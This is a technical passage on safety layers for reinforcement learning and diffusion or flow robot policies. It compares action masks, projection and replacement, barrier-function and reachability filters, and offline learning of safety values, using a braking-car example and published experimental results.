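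Continuous actions cannot be checked one by one, so the layer needs a description of the whole safe action set. Z(s) becomes an integral over that set, and drawing from the masked distribution may require its own sampling algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 works on provably safe learning and knew of no mask for continuous actions, so they proposed a simple one that rescales the full range of each action dimension to the safe range. For the car, a proposed action a becomes a/2 − 2.5, which turns +5 into 0 and 0 into −2.5.

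Rescaling works only when the safe action set is a box whose sides line up with the action dimensions. A quadrotor confined to a vertical plane is controlled by two thrusts. Their sum lifts it and their difference tilts it, so the safe range of one thrust depends on the other. When Stolz and colleagues tried to fit a safe box for such a quadrotor, the optimisation often had no solution.

### Ray, generator and distributional masks

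In 2024, Stolz and colleagues extended continuous masking from boxes to convex sets in general. They trained with policy gradient methods, which sample actions and then raise or lower log π(a|s) for each action in proportion to its advantage. The advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Masking changes the action distribution, so it can also change this update.

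The ray mask moves every action along a straight line towards the centre c of the safe action set. Let λ_safe be the distance from c to the edge of the safe set in the direction of the proposal, and λ_all the distance to the edge of the full action range. The executed action is:

a_safe = c + (λ_safe/λ_all)·(a − c)

For the car, c is −2.5. Above c there are 2.5 units of safe range and 7.5 units of full range, so the mask shrinks distances from c to a third. It moves +5 to 0, but it also moves 0, which was already safe, to −1.67. Below c the safe and full ranges end at the same point, so the mask changes nothing. After masking, a uniform proposal has three quarters of its probability between −2.5 and 0. The map is one-to-one and does not depend on the network's parameters, so the update to log π is the same as without the mask. For a zonotope, finding the edge requires solving a small optimisation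 problem for every action.

With the generator mask, the policy outputs multipliers for the generators of a zonotope instead of an action. The executed action is c + Gβ, where c is the zonotope's center, the columns of the matrix G are its generators, and β is the list of multipliers, each between −1 and 1. If β follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the action follows a normal distribution with mean c + Gμ and covariance GΣGᵀ. When G is square and invertible, the policy gradient stays the same. With more generators than action dimensions, different multipliers can produce the same action, and the gradient needs a correction that Stolz and colleagues derive. Computing the action from β takes only a matrix multiplication and an addition. However, a normal distribution is unbounded, so the controller must still clip β to its range, and the density formula doesn't account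 for this clipping.

The distributional mask uses the exact masked density π(a|s)/Z(s). No simple formula exists for sampling from this density on a general convex set, so Stolz and colleagues use a random walk. Each step picks a random direction and draws a new point along that line inside the safe set. With N action dimensions, the walk takes N³ steps before returning an action.

The correct gradient for this mask is ∇log π(a|s) − ∇log Z(s), but Stolz and colleagues drop the second term because they cannot compute it for zonotopes. With exact advantages and one update per batch, the missing term cancels on average, because Z(s) does not depend on the sampled action and exact advantages average to zero under the policy. It does not cancel when an algorithm such as PPO reuses a batch for several updates, because Z changes along with the network. Stolz and colleagues suspect that the simplification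 slowed learning.

*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) avoids the random walk when the safe set is a box and the policy treats each action dimension independently. Each dimension then has a truncated distribution with an exact formula. The policy samples from it by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and computing the matching quantile. If the car's proposal distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, a draw of 0.5 gives an acceleration of about −1.6.

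The choice of layer matters more when a policy strongly favours an unsafe action. This table gives the average executed acceleration for the uniform proposal and for a normal proposal with mean +3 and standard deviation 1. For the generator mask, β is a/5.

| Layer | Uniform proposal | Proposal around +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional mask | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Ray mask | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Generator mask | −2.5 | −1.0 |
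| Projection | −1.25 | 0.0 |
| Replacement with full braking | −3.75 | −5.0 |
| Random replacement | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Only about 0.13 percent of the proposals around +3 are safe. The distributional mask multiplies their density by about 740, and since nearly all of them lie just below 0, the mask behaves almost like projection. It also relies on the far tail of the policy's distribution, where a learned model has the least training data.

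The ray and generator masks need only samples from the policy, so in principle they can also be applied to the output of a diffusion model, whose density takes a lot of computation to evaluate. A diffusion policy can also apply the constraint during denoising, before the action is complete.

### Experiments with continuous masks

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO on four tasks with each mask, with random replacement and with no protection, using ten random seeds per setting. In the Seeker task, a point must reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two tasks require a quadrotor to hover stably. The fourth limits the total motor power of a two-legged walker, as an example of a constraint unrelated to safety. The table gives average returns (higher is better) and the average share of the full action range that each constraint allows.

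| | Seeker | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| PPO without a layer | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Masking clearly beat replacement on Seeker and the walker, but on the quadrotors the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the first three tasks, that masking has the advantage when the allowed share is not too small. The walker doesn't fit this pattern, because masking won there even though the allowed share was the smallest.

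Without a safety layer, the walker scored only 1 because the test ended the episode after any action over the power limit. Without that rule, PPO scored 2,178, but only 0.05 percent of its actions stayed within the limit. With the ray mask, every action stayed within the limit and the reward was about 11 percent lower than PPO's, although individual runs varied widely.

Training the walker took 0.35 hours without a safety layer, 0.56 with the generator mask, 0.88 with replacement and 0.96 with the ray mask. The distributional mask was left out because it would have needed about 60 hours. On Seeker, even the generator mask took about 15 times as long as plain PPO, mainly because the program had to compute a new safe action set at every step.

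### The survey benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues had earlier compared all three interventions on two balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a planar quadrotor with random disturbances. Every layer used the same controlled invariant set, so differences in the results come from the interventions rather than the safety check. They trained five algorithms, each with ten random seeds. In the main comparison, replacement picked a random safe action, and masking used the box rescaling described above.

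As the theory predicts, no protected policy violated the constraint. Replacement earned the most reward on the quadrotor when averaged over the five algorithms, but the ranking of the methods varies by algorithm. The table shows the average quadrotor reward after training for three of the algorithms, where values closer to zero are better. TD3 uses a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in the same state.

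| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Each method wins or loses once here, so the average is little help in choosing a layer for a particular policy. Projection also intervened more often. With SAC, another of the five algorithms, it changed 52 percent of actions and earned less reward than random replacement, which changed 5 percent.

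Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build it on. They found replacement the easiest to implement for continuous actions, and masking easy and effective for discrete ones. Their continuous mask was limited by its box shape, a problem that later masks reduced. Both tasks also reward staying near a balance point well inside the safe region. The interventions could rank differently on a task such as racing, which rewards driving close to the boundary.

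### Training on the proposed or the executed action

When the safety layer changes an action, the designer must choose whether to record the proposed action or the executed one for training. For example, if the policy proposes +3 and projection changes it to 0, the training record can pair the next state with +3 or with 0, which produced that state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action.

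For the policy itself, whether to record the proposed or the executed action depends on the algorithm. PPO is an on-policy method, so its updates assume that the current policy drew the recorded actions. That assumption is false if the policy almost always proposes +3 and the record contains full braking. Krasowski and colleagues tested both options on the quadrotor, using discrete PPO with random replacement. The reward was −0.13, with interventions in 2 percent of steps, when they recorded the proposed action, and −0.42, with interventions in 82 percent of steps, when they recorded the executed one. TD3, which can learn from actions chosen by other policies, did about equally well either way, with a reward of −0.19 for proposed actions and −0.18 for executed ones.

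*FAITH* (2026), a method tested on simulated humanoids and other systems, makes the same division. It updates the task policy with PPO, using the probabilities of the proposed actions and the returns from the filtered actions. It trains its safety critic separately, on stored experience.

Recording proposed actions treats the safety layer as part of the environment. The car then behaves as if its accelerator had no effect beyond 0. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this need not reduce long-run reward, provided the layer passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. The policy can then produce any safe behaviour but no unsafe behaviour. The best return in the filtered environment therefore equals the best return of any safe policy, and an algorithm that finds the optimum in ordinary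 problems of this type also finds it there. In tests on Safety-Gymnasium, they saw no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered policies.

The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the feasible region, a feasible start, and the same layer in training and deployment. It describes where training ends up but not how long it takes, and it does not cover a generative policy that learned from demonstrations without the layer. Earlier studies of control systems, cited by Oh and colleagues, found that a policy trained without knowledge of its safety layer may keep proposing unsafe actions, and that the repeated corrections can make the system oscillate.

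Learning can be slow because different unsafe proposals lead to the same result. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. For the car, projection turns every proposal between 0 and +5 into 0, so all of them earn the same reward. An accurate critic of proposed actions is therefore flat over this range, and its gradient does not move a policy that proposes +3 towards 0.

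The alternative is to make projection the last layer of the policy network. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and training passes the critic's gradient back through the projection. The problem remains because the projection's output is 0 for every proposal between 0 and +5, so its gradient there is zero. With several action dimensions, projection loses only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary. A fixed fallback loses the whole gradient because, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out, the executed action no longer depends on the policy.

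Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether projection is treated as part of the environment or placed inside the policy network. The updates are also identical for policies that sample their actions and use a state-value critic. With TD3, however, treating projection as part of the environment worked clearly better on three of four tasks, and several runs with projection inside the network never converged. One explanation is that a learned critic's gradient is rarely exactly zero, while the projection's gradient always vanishes.

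A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. With a weight of 0.1, a proposal of +5 reduces the car's reward by 2.5 points and a proposal of +1 reduces it by 0.1, so the two proposals again receive different rewards. Markgraf and colleagues also tried a second critic that predicts future penalties. With such additions, the version with projection inside the network matched or beat the penalised environment version, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. In the survey benchmark, a constant penalty for each intervention gave the best results of the recording schemes. With continuous PPO and random replacement, it cut the intervention rate from 23 to 10 percent.

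The penalty applies only when a policy proposes an unsafe action. A policy that adds random variation to its actions will propose some unsafe ones whenever it operates close to the boundary, so the penalty pushes it away from the boundary. This may be why penalties slightly lowered the return of A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, when Markgraf and colleagues tested it on a task whose shortest safe path runs close to obstacles.

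Without a penalty, a policy can come to depend on the layer. The car gets the same reward for proposing +3 as for proposing 0, so training may settle on either. If someone then removes the layer, half a second at +3 leaves the car 9.6 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 13.2 metres. Changing the type of layer causes a milder problem, since a policy that relied on projection to hold its speed would brake fully under replacement. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

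Policies can also come to depend on randomness in the safety layer or in their own sampling. In the Seeker task of Stolz and colleagues, the replacement agent often reached the goal during training but missed it in all ten of the test runs they display. They attribute the difference to testing the policy deterministically, without the random sampling used in training.

### Empty, split and under-approximated safe sets

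With exact safety values and a feasible start, the safe action set is never empty, but it can become too small for some methods. After the car holds its speed for half a second, −5 is the only safe action. A continuous policy gives zero probability to any single value, so Z is zero and the distributional mask is undefined. Projection and replacement with full braking still return −5. If the policy has to choose from −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, a mask removes every action, even though the state is feasible.

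Projection has a similar problem. Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors often left the optimisation without a solution, so they recommend reusing an earlier solution or switching to a failsafe controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for a fixed number of steps for a nearby action that a learned critic certifies, and uses a learned fallback policy if the search fails. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-change mask that switches to adaptive cruise control when no safe manoeuvre remains. Masks and projections therefore both need a replacement action. If the state itself is infeasible, no action can prevent a violation, but the action with the lowest Q_h keeps the worst future violation as small as possible.

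The safe action set can also have a gap. If an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, the safe steering values might run from −1 to −0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. Projection changes a proposed value of 0.05 into 0.3 and a proposed value of −0.05 into −0.3, so a tiny change in the policy's output reverses the steering direction. If the proposals hover around 0, the car may swerve left and right as it approaches the obstacle. An exact mask preserves the policy's relative probabilities for the safe actions on each side, but the controller may still pick a different side at each step unless it samples a whole action chunk.

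The ray and generator masks cannot represent the gap between the two steering ranges. The generator mask uses a zonotope, which has no gaps. The ray mask needs a safe centre, but the midpoint between the ranges is unsafe. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the ray mask works for any star-shaped set, not only convex ones. A star-shaped set has a centre from which straight lines to all other points stay inside the set, so two separate ranges cannot form one.

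Engineers usually keep one convex piece and discard the rest. In the Seeker task, Stolz and colleagues replaced the space around the round obstacle with a half-plane that touches its near side. *X-Safe* (2026) applies a ray mask to robot arms whose policies output action sequences. It uses the arm's geometry and the objects in the scene to build a convex safe region around the arm's configuration. Choosing which piece to keep can override the policy. If most of the demonstrations pass on the left but the layer keeps only the right-hand steering range, it forces the policy into the behaviour it produces least often.

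Even a connected safe set is often too complicated to compute exactly, so the layer certifies a smaller one. If it can certify only accelerations from −5 to −3 for the car, then under the uniform proposal, projection puts 80 percent of the probability at −3 and replacement puts 80 percent at full braking. The layer now blocks some safe behaviour, so the result of Oh and colleagues no longer guarantees the best safe policy. At most, training can find the best policy that the layer certifies.

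The loss grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. The walker's power limit restricts actions to a six-dimensional ball, and the largest cube inside it contains only about 6 percent of its volume. Stolz and colleagues fit the ball more closely with a zonotope that has 36 generators. But with the generator mask, the policy then has to output 36 numbers to control six motors. In early trials, the generator mask did better relative to the ray mask with a cruder zonotope that had only 12 generators.

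## Applying the constraint to diffusion and flow policies at run time

A diffusion or flow policy generates a whole sequence of actions in many small steps, so a safety layer can intervene at several points. It can check the finished sequence, discard a bad sequence and draw another, or correct the sample at every step. Some layers use reachability analysis or a barrier function, while others check actions against a fixed allowed set without accounting for where those actions lead.

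### Braking along the planned path

RAIL (Reachability-Aided Imitation Learning) uses reachability analysis to check finished sequences. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) write in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that RAIL always keeps a failsafe plan ready, a stopping motion that stays as close as possible to the policy's trajectory. They add that RAIL handles only static constraints, and that its corrections distort the policy's actions enough to cause a notable drop in task performance.

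That drop fits the objection that corrections push a robot into states its training data never covered. Römer and colleagues respond with a filter that changes the robot's speed but not its path. They turn the policy's action chunk into waypoints and compute the fastest trajectory through them that respects the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. A thousand times per second, the filter tests a short piece of this trajectory followed by braking to a standstill along the same path. It computes the space the robot could occupy, given a limited tracking error, and the space a nearby person could occupy, given limits on human speed and acceleration, sensor delay and measurement error. The robot executes the next piece if the test motion passes, and otherwise carries out the last braking motion that passed. It therefore always has a verified way to stop, by the same induction that keeps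 a system inside its feasible region.

In the stricter of two modes, the robot must stand still whenever contact is possible. The other allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough. The limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move freely, 0.014 joules for a hand the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face.

Slowing the robot down could disrupt a policy that takes speed as an input, so Römer and colleagues gave their real-robot policies only camera images and joint angles. They ran 30 trials per setting with a robot arm, using diffusion policies and SmolVLA, a flow-matching policy that follows written instructions.

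| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person, diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking blocks from a hand, diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking blocks from a hand, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding with a fork, diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Violations occurred in every trial without the filter and in none with it. A violation means that the regions the robot and the person could reach overlapped while the robot carried too much energy, not that the robot hit anyone. The feeding trials used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, followed by a demonstration with a real person.

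On the real-robot sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a filter based on a control barrier function, which steers the arm away from the person. It succeeded in 43 percent of trials, compared with 80 percent for path-consistent braking, and it often pushed the arm into positions outside the training data. In simulation, the barrier filter averaged 4 percent success over three tasks, and path-consistent braking averaged about 70 percent. The real-robot comparison is better evidence because the 4 percent score may partly reflect a filter poorly suited to the simulated tasks.

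In simulation, converting the policy's actions into joint trajectories also lowered the success rate, even before the filter stopped anything. The average fell from 91 percent with the original controller to 70 percent, with most of the loss on a task that needs high precision. Planning through all the waypoints of a chunk worked better than handling one action at a time, which reached only 44 percent.

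Braking along the path works when the obstacle eventually moves away. If someone leaves a box on the path, the robot stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave this case to future work. The method also assumes that stopping is safe, so it can't be used on an aeroplane in flight.

### Drawing another sequence

Rejection sampling does not change the policy. It draws complete sequences until one passes the check. It works with any check, including a reachability test with a fallback plan or a comparison with a fixed action set. If the check is exact, the accepted sequences follow the masked distribution π(a|s)/Z(s), because discarding unsafe draws does not change the relative probabilities of the safe ones. Rejection sampling needs no formula for the policy's density and, unlike the ray and generator masks, it works when there is a gap between two safe steering ranges.

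The controller needs 1/Z draws on average to find a safe one, where Z is the probability that a draw is safe. For the car at 15 metres, that is two draws if proposals are spread evenly from −5 to 5, but about 740 if they are clustered around +3. In the clustered case, a controller that draws 64 candidates in parallel finds a safe one only 8 percent of the time. Longer action sequences are less likely to pass. If each of 16 actions independently had a 90 percent chance of being safe, only 19 percent of sequences would pass.

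Real action sequences are not independent in this way, so the loss is smaller, but candidates also tend to fail together. If the policy has only one cluster of actions, as Pan and colleagues mostly found, and that cluster runs into a newly placed obstacle, drawing more samples won't find a way around it, and the controller needs a fallback.

### Correcting the sample with a barrier function

Instead of waiting for a finished sequence, a layer can steer the sample while the policy is still removing noise. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, do this with a barrier function b(x), which is at least zero when the sample x satisfies the constraint. A sample of pure noise almost never does. They therefore add an allowance ε, large enough at the start to cover the initial violation, and shrink it to zero by the last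 generation step. With K steps and a constant α, each step from x to x′ must satisfy:

b(x′) + ε′ ≥ (1 − α/K)·(b(x) + ε)

If the left side of this inequality never becomes negative, the final sample satisfies b ≥ 0, because the allowance is zero by then. At each step, the layer adds the smallest correction that makes the inequality true.

Suppose the car's acceleration must not exceed 0, so b(x) = −x, and the sampler takes ten steps. The noise sample is x = 2, so the allowance starts at 2 and falls by 0.2 per step. The policy's first denoising step would move the sample to 2.3. The allowance after that step is 1.8, so x′ may be at most 1.8, and the layer subtracts 0.5. The allowance then continues to fall, to 1.6, 1.4 and eventually 0. If the policy keeps moving the sample upwards, the final action is exactly 0, the same result as projection. If the policy is instead moving the sample towards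 −3, the layer changes nothing.

The inequality can also exclude safe actions. Gadginmath and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their experiments. This value lets the left side shrink by only about 40 percent over the whole run, so a noise sample that starts at −1 must end at or below about −0.6, even though every value up to 0 is safe.

When the barrier function b is curved, the layer replaces it with a linear approximation at the current sample, which gives the correction in closed form. The proof applies to the exact inequality rather than the approximate one the program enforces, and Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the error that accumulates over a full run. They tested the method on the T-shaped block-pushing task, with a constraint on how sharply the planned waypoints could bend on average. Over 100 episodes, the original diffusion policy broke this limit 14 times per episode, while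 the corrected policy never did. Both earned a reward of 0.92, but the correction increased the time to generate a sequence from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

The barrier function's inequality here links successive generation steps rather than successive moments of the robot's motion, so it involves no model of the robot. Gadginmath and colleagues point out that avoiding collisions would require a dynamics model to translate actions into states.

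### When to enforce the constraint during sampling

The controller executes only the fully denoised action, so intermediate samples can safely violate the constraint. Forcing them to satisfy it can be harmful because they do not yet show which action the policy will produce. Constraining only the final action leaves the sampler free to pass through any intermediate samples.

Gadginmath and colleagues argue that corrections change the distribution least early on, when the noise is strong. They bound the divergence between the corrected and original distributions by a sum of each correction's squared size divided by the squared noise level. The same correction therefore adds one sixteenth as much to the bound at a noise level of 2 as at 0.5. This derivation works for corrections chosen before the sampler draws its noise, but their method chooses them afterwards. In the car example, the corrected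 sampler returns exactly 0 with positive probability, while the original policy has a smooth density and gives that value probability zero, so the divergence is infinite whatever the sum is. The ratio is still a reasonable rule of thumb for how noticeable a correction is amid the noise.

*SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion about timing. It leaves the flow untouched for an initial period, because early corrections can push a plan away from learned behaviour and every later step carries the disturbance forward. In its maze task, even a short delay was enough for high rewards. Gadginmath and colleagues varied the timing in an image-generation test and found almost no effect on image quality, although late enforcement made the straight-line approximation nearly four times less accurate than early enforcement. The difference in samplers might explain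 the disagreement, because diffusion sampling adds fresh noise that can wash out an early disturbance, while a flow follows a fixed course from its starting noise.

Unlike the layer for the block-pushing arm, SAD-Flower does use the robot's dynamics. Each sample is a plan that contains both states and actions. Once corrections begin, every update adds the smallest change in velocity that meets three kinds of condition:

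- a barrier condition for each planned state;
- a barrier condition for each planned action;
- a condition that shrinks the mismatch between each planned state and the one that a known or learned dynamics model predicts from the state before it.

The conditions become much stricter towards the end of sampling. The mismatch condition matters because a layer that separately moves each planned position out of an obstacle can leave a jump between neighbouring positions that no vehicle could follow.

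Huang and colleagues tested the method on mazes with new obstacles and on simulated walking robots with a limit on torso height. This table gives both the largest violations in the planned trajectories and the normalised reward, with plain flow matching on the left of each arrow and SAD-Flower on the right. Labels in brackets describe the training data.

| Task | State violation | Action violation | Reward |
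|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 0.37 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 1.43 → 1.42 |
| One-legged hopper (partly expert) | 0.11 → 0.00 | 0.17 → 0.00 | 1.02 → 0.93 |
| Two-legged walker (partly expert) | 0.40 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 1.07 → 0.89 |
| Two-legged walker (mediocre) | 0.21 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.42 |

In the maze, the obstacles leave the route to the goal open, so enforcing safety reduces performance very little. The height limit, however, conflicts with jumping and fast walking. When Huang and colleagues lowered the hopper's limit from 1.6 to 1.4, the plans still satisfied it, but the reward fell from 0.93 to 0.26. The safety guarantee assumes that some correction satisfies all the conditions at every update. The plans also retained a small mismatch with the dynamics, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to the finite number of generation steps.

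*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) requires the barrier function b to keep at least a fraction 1 − α of its value from each planned physical state to the next. Two of its three variants subtract a multiple of the constraint's gradient from each denoising update and raise the multiple while samples violate the constraint on average. The third projects every sample onto the allowed set.

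An average is a weak requirement, since plans that satisfy the constraint by 1 metre can cancel out plans that violate it by 1 metre. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting only the violations, which would prevent this. But their smooth formula for doing so, g/(1 + e^(−g)) for a violation g, is slightly negative for safe plans, so an equal mix of plans with g = −1 and g = 0.4 still passes.

They also assume that the control inputs have no limits, but the car is hard to keep safe only because its braking is limited. If b is the distance from the wall, a plan can satisfy the barrier condition by slowing the car by 10 metres per second in a single step, which real brakes cannot do.

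### Scaling each step inside a fixed set

Geometric methods keep every intermediate sample inside the allowed set, including the initial noise. This is possible when the set is convex, because a straight line from a noise sample to a recorded action stays in the set if both endpoints do. This avoids the earlier difficulty with noisy samples because the policy learns from the start on noise that satisfies the constraint.

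*ActSafeGuard* does this for flow policies by shortening any step that would cross a boundary. Let v be the network's predicted velocity and N the number of steps. The update is:

x′ = x + min(1, ρ)·v/N

Here ρ is the largest factor by which the step v/N can be scaled while keeping the sample inside the set. For limits written as linear inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, ρ is the smallest value of (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)/(aᵢ·v/N) over the boundaries that the step approaches. Suppose the car may choose from −5 to 0, the sample starts at −1, and each of ten steps would add 0.4. The sample moves to −0.6 and then to −0.2. The next step would reach 0.2, so ρ is 0.5 and the sample lands on 0, where later upward steps have no effect.

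With several action dimensions, if one joint is at its limit and the network pushes it further, ρ is zero and the whole step is lost, including the movement of the other joints. Projection would remove only the outward part. ActSafeGuard therefore also runs during training, so that the network learns to turn along a boundary instead of pushing into it. When the researchers stopped training gradients from passing through the scaling factor, the success rate for placing a shoe under position and velocity limits fell from 98 to 3 percent. For placing a cup under position limits alone, it fell only from 97 to 95 percent.

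In 100 episodes on each of four simulated tasks, the unprotected π0.5 policy stayed within both kinds of limit in 48 percent of steps and completed 75 percent of episodes. With ActSafeGuard, it stayed within them in every step and completed 81.5 percent of episodes. Clipping the finished sequence also gave full compliance, with 77 percent success, so there is only modest evidence that training with the layer improves average success.

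*PolyFlow* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the constraint boundary into the network's output. The network predicts a direction and a fraction γ between 0 and 1. If z is the point where that direction meets the boundary, the update is x′ = x + γ(z − x), which cannot leave a convex set. Unlike a layer added to a finished policy, this method requires training a new policy.

Ma and colleagues tested PolyFlow in a maze whose free space they divided into convex corridors. All of its plans were free of collisions, compared with 84.5 percent for a standard flow policy with the same ten steps and 53 percent for a barrier-based method. For a simulated hopper with a complicated set of state limits, all of PolyFlow's plans obeyed the limits, compared with 0.5 percent of the standard policy's. Average return rose from 2,450 to 2,949, but individual runs varied by more than that difference. Ma and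 colleagues suggest that the constraint steers the policy towards better examples because low-return recordings often contain unsafe behaviour.

Those perfect scores are for the plans. Ma and colleagues state that the hopper can still violate its limits when it moves, because the constraint applies to predicted states, which the executed motion does not match exactly.

### What "100 percent" covers

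Several of these methods report perfect or zero-violation results, but the results refer to different constraints.

| Method | Constraint | Model of the dynamics | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues (reachability) | No contact, or only gentle contact, with a moving person | Limits on tracking error and on human motion | Until the robot stands still, renewed every millisecond |
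| Gadginmath and colleagues (barrier on the sample) | Smoothness of the waypoints | None | One sequence of 16 waypoints |
| Huang and colleagues (barrier with dynamics) | Limits on planned states and actions | Known or learned | To the end of the plan |
| *ActSafeGuard* (fixed action set) | Joint positions and changes per step | None | One sequence of 50 actions |
| Ma and colleagues (fixed convex set) | Linear limits on planned states or on actions | None for the maze and hopper | To the end of the plan |

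A fixed action bound cannot keep the car safe. Suppose the demonstrations contain accelerations from −5 to +1, and a layer enforces that range. At 15 metres from the wall and 10 metres per second, the layer allows a proposed acceleration of +1, which leaves the car too little room to stop. The car then brakes fully but still hits the wall, even though every action was within the bound.

Lowering the upper limit to 0 does not help. After holding its speed for two steps, the car is 5 metres from the wall and will hit it at about 7 metres per second even under full braking. Holding speed was safe at the first step but not at the second, because the set of safe actions depends on the state. A fixed range that allows the car to hold its speed will therefore eventually allow a crash.

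Adding the dynamics solves this only if the layer's horizon is long enough. For example, a one-second plan that holds the speed constant has states 10 and then 5 metres from the wall. Both states satisfy the constraint, the actions stay within their limits, and the plan matches the dynamics exactly, but it still ends outside the feasible region.

Replanning every half second does not prevent the crash. At 10 metres from the wall, a plan to continue at constant speed for another second ends exactly at the wall, which is still allowed, so this plan passes too. By the next replan, at 5 metres, no acceptable plan exists. The car takes two seconds to stop from 10 metres per second, so a plan must either cover those two seconds or end in a state known to be feasible. Römer and colleagues include a braking motion at the end of every test for this purpose.

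### Computation time and actions without replanning

A safety layer that takes too long checks actions against a state the machine has already left. Huang and colleagues report 0.06 seconds per generation step with corrections and 0.01 without. They needed about 100 steps for plans that practically matched the dynamics, or 6 seconds per plan. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 60 metres in that time. Their comparison method, which solves a harder optimisation at every step, took more than 4 seconds per step. Geometric updates are much faster. For the hopper with complicated limits, PolyFlow took 0.08 seconds per plan, while a barrier-based method took 15 seconds.

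If the delay is short and predictable, the layer can check the sequence from the state the machine will be in when the sequence begins. It also needs a safe fallback in case the computation overruns. The filter of Römer and colleagues uses the last verified braking motion. One of their checks takes 0.2 milliseconds on average, and computing a new trajectory takes about 5 milliseconds.

With π0.5, ActSafeGuard ran 20 of the 50 predicted actions before replanning, while Zhang and colleagues executed only the first. The joint limits still hold for all 20 actions because they depend only on the robot. A limit that involves people may not hold for the whole sequence, because people can move while the actions run. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds between new action sequences in Römer and colleagues' real-robot tests, but only 2 millimetres between the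 filter's checks. A layer that approved the whole 0.2 seconds at once would have to keep the robot at least 40 centimetres further from the person.

Generating a new sequence more often would reduce that distance but give the policy more chances to switch between ways of doing the task. Running the safety check separately avoids this trade-off because the robot can follow one sequence and still brake partway through.

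## Training generative policies on a learned safe region

A run-time layer corrects a policy that learned without regard to safety. A policy can also learn to propose safe actions if training uses the safety value to decide which actions to favour. For most robots, the equations of motion aren't known accurately enough to compute that value, so it must also be learned from recorded steps.

### Learning the safety value from recordings

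The recursion for the safety value needs to know which state follows an action, and a recorded step already contains the answer. For a step from s to s′ with action a, training moves the network's estimate Q_h(s, a) towards

(1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

This is the discounted recursion of Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, but it uses the recorded next state instead of a model's prediction. V_h(s′) should be the lowest Q_h among all actions available in s′, but in offline learning the lowest estimate tends to belong to an untried action whose Q_h the network underestimates. The recursion then passes this error back to earlier states, so unsafe states can appear feasible.

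Zheng and colleagues take the minimum only over actions that appear in the data. Their method, FISOR (Feasibility-guided Safe Offline RL), trains V_h as a separate network with a lopsided squared error, a technique called reversed expectile regression. If u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s) for a recorded action a, the loss is

|τ − 1(u > 0)|·u²

where 1(u > 0) equals 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, recorded actions with Q_h above V_h have a weight of 0.1, and those with Q_h below it have a weight of 0.9. Low values therefore pull V_h down much harder than high values pull it up.

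Suppose the recordings for the car 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second contain accelerations of −5, −2, 0, 1 and 5 equally often. Their Q_h values are −5, −2.15, 0, 1.15 and 6.25. Ordinary regression (τ = 0.5) would set V_h to the average, 0.05, and wrongly mark the state as infeasible. V_h is −3.06 with τ = 0.9 and −4.75 with τ = 0.99, which is close to the true minimum of −5.

The result also depends on how often the safe action appears in the data. If only one recorded driver in a hundred brakes fully and the rest accelerate at 1, τ = 0.9 gives a V_h of 0.64, and the state again looks infeasible. In a small navigation task, Zheng and colleagues found that lower τ produces a smaller, more cautious feasible region. Raising τ enlarges the region, but V_h then depends more heavily on the lowest estimates of Q_h, including any that are too low.

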